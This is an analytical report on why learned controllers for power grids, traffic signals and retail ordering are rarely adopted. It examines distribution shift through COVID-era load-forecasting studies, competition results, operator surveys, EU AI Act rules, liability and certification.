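EDF, the main French electricity provider, forecasts demand with a generalised additive model. The model adds up separate effects, such as those of temperature, time of year and the previous day's demand, each fitted to past data as a curve or coefficient. Its error is usually around 1%, but it rose to around 5% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, all at EDF, tested ways to adjust the model automatically in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020).

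Their main method keeps the shape of each effect f but multiplies it by a coefficient θ that can change from day to day. With only about ten coefficients to adjust, the model can learn from very little data. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, updates the coefficients. For a single effect, the update is

new θ = θ + [Pf / (Pf² + σ²)] × (actual demand − forecast)

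new P = P − P²f² / (Pf² + σ²) + Q.

P is the current uncertainty about θ, σ² is the variance of the random noise in demand, and Q sets how much θ may drift between observations.

Suppose f is 1, θ is 1, and demand drops to 0.9. If P is a ninth of σ², the fraction in square brackets is 0.1 and θ falls only to 0.99. If P is nine times σ², the fraction is 0.9 and θ falls to 0.91. A small P makes the model less sensitive to noise but slower to react to a sudden change. Obst and colleagues therefore also tried a version with a large increase in P at the start of lockdown. Each half-hour of the day has its own model, which gets only one new observation a day.

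| Forecast | Before lockdown | First month | Next seven and a half weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, steady drift | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, P raised at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fixed model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Fixed model treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of all the forecasts tested | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

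The fixed model had not recovered when the study ended, 12 weeks after lockdown began, but the combination was close to its normal accuracy after the first month. The combination's results give a rough measure of the fixed model's shift loss. Adaptation could have avoided at least 2.3 of the 3.4 percentage points by which the fixed model's error rose in the first month, and nearly all of the rise in the following weeks.

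Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers also applied the changes seen there to the French model. This cut the typical error by about a third on the first two days compared with the fixed model, but later did worse than making no adjustment because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. The Saturday forecast was poor on its own but useful in the combination, because it was too low when the other forecasts were too high.

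These results are somewhat better than a live system would have achieved, because the models used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts and the researchers knew about the lockdown when they designed the methods. The version with the raised P also requires someone to flag that a break has occurred.

### A live test a year later

A competition in early 2021 avoided some of this hindsight because teams received the latest data only after submitting each day's forecast. For 30 days in January and February, they forecast hourly electricity demand in an undisclosed city 16 to 40 hours ahead. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) reports that 20 teams finished, and that only nine did significantly better than a benchmark that repeated demand from the latest complete day of the same type. All the teams used recent data to retrain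 or update their models.

Two of the French researchers won, with an average error of 10.84 megawatts, about 1% of the city's average demand. In de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, they compare fixed and adaptive versions of several models, all trained on data from before 2020. The errors are in megawatts:

| Model | Early 2020, fixed | Early 2021, fixed | Early 2021, best adaptive version |
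|---|---|---|---|
| Recent demand only | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| Additive | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.3 |

The model that used only recent demand was the least accurate before the pandemic and the most accurate fixed model a year later. Its error nearly halved, which suggests that early 2021 was easier to forecast. Comparing errors before and after would therefore understate how outdated the linear and additive models had become.

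Adaptation could also increase errors. One version assumed that the coefficients had changed once, in March 2020, and then stayed constant. This had worked well during the French lockdown, but here it more than doubled the neural network's error, to 35.4 megawatts. The assumption was probably reasonable for the first few weeks but not for the following year.

Manual changes didn't help the winners either. They kept altering their method during the competition, and on one day relied on a single model because it had done best the week before. Without these changes, their error would have been 10.51 megawatts. PJM's dispatchers had better grounds for intervening in March 2020 because they knew that businesses were closing, whereas the winners were mostly reacting to a few days of results.

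A model that adapts to a temporary change may also have to unlearn it. RTO Insider's *COVID-19* reports that PJM tried to stop its short-term forecasting algorithm from using any data from the pandemic period.

### An energy crisis and a winter storm

French demand changed abruptly again during the energy crisis of 2022, when the government asked people to save electricity. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* that demand from October to the end of February was 10.6% lower than temperature and time of year would have predicted. A fixed additive model and a random forest, a common machine-learning method, both had errors of 3.5%, while the best adaptive models had errors of 1.8% to 1.9%. Continued updating mattered much more than the choice between a conventional statistical model and a machine-learning one.

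Adding mobile-phone data on how many people were at work reduced the random forest's error to 2.7% and the best combination's error from 1.8% to 1.6%. The data captures part of the change in the model's inputs, so a model that has already learned how demand falls when offices are empty can apply that pattern in a crisis absent from its training data. However, the fixed additive model's error fell only to 3.3%, so it still needed updating.

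PJM overestimated demand during Winter Storm Fern in late January 2026, with relatively high errors (RTO Insider's *PJM*, 2026). The operator attributed this to higher temperatures than forecast and to school and office closures (Cape Gazette's *PJM*, 2026). Only the closures changed how demand responds to the weather. The error in the temperature forecast would have caused errors even with a perfect demand model.

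The storm barely shows in monthly figures. PJM's average hourly error was 1.73% in January (PJM, *System Operations Report*, 2026) and 1.76% in February (Smith and Kimmel, *System Operations Report*, 2026). But Enverus, which sells a competing forecast, puts PJM's error at 3.89% for 26–30 January, compared with 1.83% for its own model. If its figure is comparable with PJM's, those five days produced more than a third of the month's total error. There could have been equally bad weeks in 2020 that don't show in the monthly figures.

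Less drastic changes in demand can also cause trouble. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists load forecasting among the challenges of December 2025 because the cold spell that month was the first of the season.

### Why a forecast is easier to repair than a controller

A day-ahead forecast hardly affects the demand it predicts, and the actual demand is known the next day whatever the forecast was. The Kalman filter depends on this. A traffic signal controller has neither advantage, because its timings affect the queues it observes. The quick recovery of adaptive forecasts is therefore encouraging for controllers that use a separate forecast, as Fugu does for video, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast a whole learned policy could recover.

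Forecast errors in 2020 did little damage. Bryson reports that no problems with power stations or lines affected PJM's operations or reliability. Some European grids had more difficulty, but mainly because demand itself was so low. CIGRE's *System operations impact of COVID-19* describes high voltages, which operators managed by temporarily disconnecting lines and changing the output of power stations. Operators would have needed to do this even with a perfect forecast, and a learned voltage controller might not have encountered such conditions before.

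### Shops and warehouses

In a University of Warwick survey of 105 retailers in Europe, Asia and the Americas, 58% said they had needed a high degree of manual intervention to respond to changes in demand and supply during the pandemic, and 61% used stock as a buffer.

Modern Materials Handling's *Study from Blue Yonder and WMG takes a long look* gives an example of how manual interventions can interact. Store managers saw products selling unusually fast and placed special orders. When many stores did this at once, the distribution centre ran out and its planners had to override their own orders to suppliers, so the manual corrections created a bullwhip effect of their own.

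Software companies also acknowledge the problem. SAP writes that the first weeks of the pandemic showed that automation sometimes needs "a manual push-start". Retailers with several separate systems had to repeat corrections that a retailer with one central forecast could make in one place. PARCEL's *Responding to Supply Chain Disruptions Using AI* describes a media company selling in more than 70 countries that had to correct its demand forecasts after lockdown.

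Manual intervention is weak evidence of distribution shift, however, because it is common in normal times. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a peer-reviewed study of 19,417 product-store combinations at a supermarket chain, found that managers consistently changed the orders the system advised, moving them from busy days to quieter ones. The survey's 58% would be stronger evidence alongside a figure for the same retailers in an ordinary year. The survey also doesn't separate learned systems from conventional ones.

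Blue Yonder, which worked on the survey and sells ordering software, says that retailers using its AI detected the rise in demand faster and reacted automatically. Reacting fast helps if the rise lasts, but it leaves retailers with a surplus if shoppers were only stocking up.

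## What operators, engineers and regulators say prevents adoption

Researchers compile most published lists of obstacles to learned control from other research papers. For their 2022 list on traffic signals, Chen and colleagues searched Google Scholar for earlier reviews, took four obstacles from them, and then looked for work on each one, including accounts of adaptive signals already in use. They recommend consulting the agencies that run signals, but did not survey them. Most surveys of practitioners cover electricity, where respondents tend to name data, skills and regulation as obstacles.

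### How much of each traffic obstacle is distribution shift

Each of the four obstacles combines distribution shift with problems that would remain even if the controller had trained under the real conditions.

| Obstacle | The part that is shift | The part that is not |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain detection | Training used perfect counts, but real detectors miss vehicles in bad weather | A road without a detector gives no controller any information |
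| Unreliable communications | Messages from the next crossing arrive late, which never happened in training | Old equipment can't exchange the data at all |
| Compliance and interpretability | Signal rules block an action that the simulator allowed | Engineers can't audit or adjust the policy |
| Mixed road users | Lorries, buses and pedestrians move differently from the simulated cars | Agencies disagree about whether trains or pedestrians should come first |

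Researchers created much of this shift by training in simplified simulators. A systematic review cited by Chen and colleagues found that 67% of papers on learned traffic signals named no specific source for the data the controller would need. Of 160 papers, three included vehicles other than private ones and one included pedestrians. A more complete simulator can fix known omissions like these, but a detector fault or storm that nobody foresaw is harder to address.

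Of the four obstacles, Chen and colleagues treat "regulatory and safety risks" as the main reason learned controllers are not deployed, whereas Taschin and colleagues name distribution shift. The two views are compatible only if those risks come largely from distribution shift.

SURTRAC, an adaptive system that runs real traffic signals without reinforcement learning (RL), had to overcome most of the same obstacles. Its designers found that detectors could underestimate queues, so they compared counts from detectors further up the road with counts at the stop line. They accepted overestimates, which only give the program some spare time. They entered the safety rules as constraints and used a standard format for messages between neighbouring crossings. These obstacles therefore don't rule out adaptive control in general. An explanation of why learned controllers are rarer has to show what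 makes them harder to install than SURTRAC.

### Learned signals since 2022

Chen and colleagues concluded from a search of academic literature that nobody had deployed an RL-based signal controller, so they could have missed a commercial product. A product's description may not show whether it uses RL to control signals, since "AI" may refer only to the software that recognises road users, as it probably does in San Anselmo.

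Traffic-R1, which has since run real signals in China, comes closer to a counterexample because RL was part of its training. But it worked under human supervision, so it counts only if a deployed controller doesn't have to act without approval. The learned controller that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 does act without approval, but it doesn't control traffic signals. The 2022 statement is also too old to show what cities use now.

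### What people in the power industry name

In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) analysed questionnaires from 15 Nordic grid operators. The respondents considered automation essential and said a more volatile grid needs more active balancing. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Bad experiences with outdated systems and too many tools had made some of them hesitant. The study concerned automation in general, so it isn't direct evidence about learned controllers.

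Fifteen answers are enough to identify common concerns but not to rank them. If one operator in five has a particular concern, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen operators has it. But if nine of the 15 mention it, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 36% to 80%. The actual uncertainty may be greater, since people who answer a questionnaire about new tools may not be typical.

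*Being in Control*, a Swedish thesis on the same kind of work, draws on interviews as well as a questionnaire. According to the thesis, operators must now act more because the grid is volatile, but they may become more passive as automation spreads, which would cause difficulties when a system fails.

Larger surveys cover broader subjects. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (2026) reports a survey of researchers and practitioners, about 52 judging by the percentages. Forecasting and grid operation were the most common uses of AI, with 23 mentions each. Even experienced users reported persistent barriers, but because the purpose was to design a course, the question was about barriers before running a model, when distribution shift doesn't yet matter.

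*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) describes a survey of system operators, utilities and vendors. About 35% of respondents considered uses such as outage management and planning for severe weather a high priority but had not yet adopted them. The paper adds that such tools must meet high safety requirements and that operators will not trust them unless they explain their predictions.

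Trade associations mostly emphasise organisation and data:

- Thirty European distribution companies named regulation as the largest external challenge to digitalising the grid, followed by a shortage of skills, according to Eurelectric's *Grid digitalisation can improve power system efficiency in Europe*. They had made the most progress in areas with clear and supportive rules, such as cybersecurity.
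- ENTSO-E and DSO Entity's *TSO-DSO Challenges & Opportunities for the Digital EU Electricity System* (2025), a joint report by the associations of transmission and distribution operators, names the quality, standardisation and accessibility of data as fundamental barriers.
- The list in ENTSO-E's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also includes the growing number of separate IT systems and the difficulty of convincing the business that AI will pay.

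Lack of interest doesn't seem to be what prevents adoption. JPT's *DNV Survey Shows Half of Energy Organizations Preparing To Integrate AI* reports that nearly half of the almost 1,300 senior energy professionals surveyed planned to bring AI-driven applications into their operations within a year. Those applications could be anything from chatbots to voltage controllers, though.

Some of these answers may refer to distribution shift without naming it. An operator who doubts a tool's reliability might be thinking of an outage missing from its training data, or of software crashes. A better survey question would be whether the operator would install the tool if it never did worse than the present controller under unfamiliar conditions, because those who would still refuse have some other reason.

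Evidence from the other industries is weaker. The published results from surveys of American transport agencies and of retailers don't include reasons for rejecting learned controllers. For mobile networks, the evidence consists of researchers' accounts of what operators fear.

### Rules for signals and for control rooms

In the United States, the federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* sets standards for when a signal is necessary, what it means and where it goes, but leaves the length of the yellow light and the all-red interval to "engineering judgement". Chen and colleagues cite a review of 15 states' policies, which include recommendations for these intervals, minimum green times and when to serve turning traffic. A learned controller would also have to use the NTCIP 1202 data standard to exchange information with existing equipment.

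A learned controller can satisfy most of these rules fairly easily. Many of the federal standards concern individual signals, so a policy that only picks among approved phases can't violate them. A mask or guard can enforce minimum greens. Engineering judgement is more of a problem, because an engineer can check every green time in a conventional plan before approving it, whereas a neural network sets its timings while it is running.

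Some rules also cause distribution shift. When a fire engine approaches, many signals switch from their normal plan to a fixed routine that clears its path. Signals typically need several cycles to recover. A learned controller would resume with long queues on the other roads, a situation its training may never have included.

Mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) require grid companies to use NERC-certified staff in the positions that direct the high-voltage grid in real time. The certificate covers a person's competence, not software. A learned controller could presumably still act under a certified operator's supervision, as other automatic equipment does, but the operator would need some basis for deciding when to overrule it.

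### The EU AI Act

Most obligations in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, these include safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, a list that does not include retail stock ordering.

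The term "safety component" originally meant a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping and a conformity assessment among the requirements for high-risk systems.

In May 2026 the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For electricity, they concern companies that a member state has designated as critical. According to the Florence School of Regulation, software that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns would be high-risk. Many other decision-support tools would not be. A monitor that detects distribution shift on a grid closely resembles the Florence School's example,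 so it could be classified as high-risk even if the learned controller it monitors is not, which might happen if the controller only reduces power losses. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the law in July 2026. The obligations for high-risk systems in infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

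The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* says that systems used solely for performance optimisation are no longer high-risk. This might exclude a signal controller that only shortens queues, particularly if a separate guard handles safety. But Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* says the narrower scope applies from August 2028. That is the date for regulated products, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers infrastructure, or whether it would take effect eight months after the obligations do.

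Companies also lack the technical standards that would make compliance easier. A system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one, on quality management. Companies therefore have no harmonised standard for showing that a voltage controller is robust to unfamiliar conditions.

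The obligations for infrastructure can't explain much of the slow adoption so far, because they haven't begun and don't apply to American cities. Uncertainty about future rules might already deter buyers in Europe. Eurelectric's *Current intelligence* reports that system operators lack guidance on which applications are high-risk and who is liable.

### Small gains, and who receives them

Regardless of shift, learned controllers may go unadopted because they aren't much better than good conventional ones. The evidence for this is mixed. Their advantage was slight on off-peak traffic in Taoyuan, but Kwesiga and colleagues found a much larger one over well-tuned actuated signals, at least in simulation and on familiar traffic.

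If a learned controller saved two seconds for each of the 30,000 vehicles that use a crossing every day, it would save nearly 17 hours a day, or about $120,000 a year at $20 an hour. But the drivers would receive this benefit, while the city would pay for the system and take the blame if it failed. Lyft and Alibaba, by contrast, keep much of what they gain from better control. This difference in incentives might explain who has adopted learned controllers about as well as distribution shift does.

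A small gain also leaves less margin for distribution shift. Suppose a controller cuts delay by 10% on ordinary days but doubles it on one day in 20. If traffic is otherwise equal, the average saving is only 4.5%. With a 30% cut on ordinary days, the average saving would be 23.5%, and the city could tolerate the bad days much more easily.

### Sensors and integration

Poor sensors and integration costs are obstacles for any controller that responds to live conditions, not only learned ones. In the Cologne simulation, failed detectors hurt MaxPressure more than they hurt a learned controller, and most of the Nashville budget went on equipment that a rule-based controller would also have needed. These obstacles probably help explain why so many American agencies have no adaptive signals, but not why a city with working detectors would choose a conventional adaptive system over a learned one.

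Learning does add some costs of its own, because a controller that needs an update whenever conditions change also needs testing each time.

Better access to real data might reduce both problems by making integration easier and simulators more accurate, though it would help less with events that the records rarely contain. In July 2026 the Commission proposed that European grid operators set up a voluntary framework for sharing grid data, partly so that others can develop and test new technology.

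### Liability, explanation and trust

Liability is uncertain even where the law has recently changed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers defective software and AI, but the Florence School of Regulation points out that if an AI system meant to improve a grid damages it, the claim may fall under national laws, which differ. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

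Distribution shift would complicate such a claim. If a blackout happened in conditions missing from the training data, the supplier could argue that the grid company had used the controller outside its intended range. The company could reply that the supplier should have trained it for a wider range. If the controller followed a conventional rule, they might still disagree about who was at fault, but they could more easily reconstruct why it acted as it did.

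The demand for explanations is better supported as an obstacle to adoption than most of the other proposed obstacles, because companies such as Lyft have chosen simpler designs to meet it. For traffic signals, Chen and colleagues describe decision trees that imitate a neural network and that people can audit.

Some interpretable designs also make behaviour under unfamiliar conditions more predictable. If a rule guarantees that a road's priority never falls as its queue grows, an engineer knows that 60 waiting cars will get at least as much priority as 40, even if no queue in training exceeded 40. A heatmap showing which part of a camera image influenced a decision provides no such guarantee. A preference for transparent controllers can therefore be partly a way of dealing with shift.

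Lack of trust is a weaker explanation by itself, since operators usually have reasons for it. The Nordic operators hesitated partly because earlier tools had disappointed them. Trust can also grow with experience, as it has among some staff in Nashville. Operator passivity, which *Being in Control* describes, is the more lasting difficulty. A learned controller is most likely to fail under unusual conditions, and by then the operator who has to take over may be out of practice.

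### The reply from certification

Someone who believes that distribution shift is the main obstacle can accept much of this and still argue that shift causes several of the other problems people name, such as compliance and liability. On this view, nobody can certify how a learned controller will behave under unfamiliar conditions, so engineers won't approve it, lawyers can't assign responsibility and operators don't trust it.

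The reply is partly right, but it conflates certifying what the controller will do with certifying what will happen on the network as a result.

For a small policy, an engineer can check the first exhaustively. The Interstate 24 policy chooses a speed limit from two speeds, two occupancies and the limit on the next sign. Rounding speeds to whole miles per hour up to 100, and occupancies to whole percentages, gives about 520 million combinations. A computer processing a million combinations per second could list the policy's choice for each in less than nine minutes. Larger policies quickly become impossible to check this way. For a crossing with 16 lanes and between 0 and 20 vehicles in each, the same computer would need about 45 million years. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove a property for all combinations without listing them.

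Such a list does not show how drivers will respond in snow. Their response depends on the road, and any proof about it needs a model of snowy traffic that may be wrong. Conventional controllers have the same limitation. Engineers accept a fixed-time plan mainly because they can see what the signal will do and have long experience of the results, even though nobody certifies that the plan will prevent gridlock after a stadium closes its car park.

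Certification matters more when a short list of rules cannot exclude the dangerous actions. For traffic signals and speed limits, such rules largely can, and in Tennessee they allowed a learned policy to work without human approval of each decision. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about delay. On a power grid, the danger often comes from a permitted switching action that overloads lines elsewhere. The action's safety then depends on its outcome, which nobody can certify, so the lack of certification is a much stronger objection to learned control of grids.

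The pattern of adoption only moderately supports the view that certification is the main barrier. If it were, learned software should spread first where mistakes do little harm or where people review its advice, as it has in video streaming, ride-hailing and grid control rooms. But conventional adaptive traffic signals, which avoid much of the certification problem, should then be common too, and in the United States they aren't.
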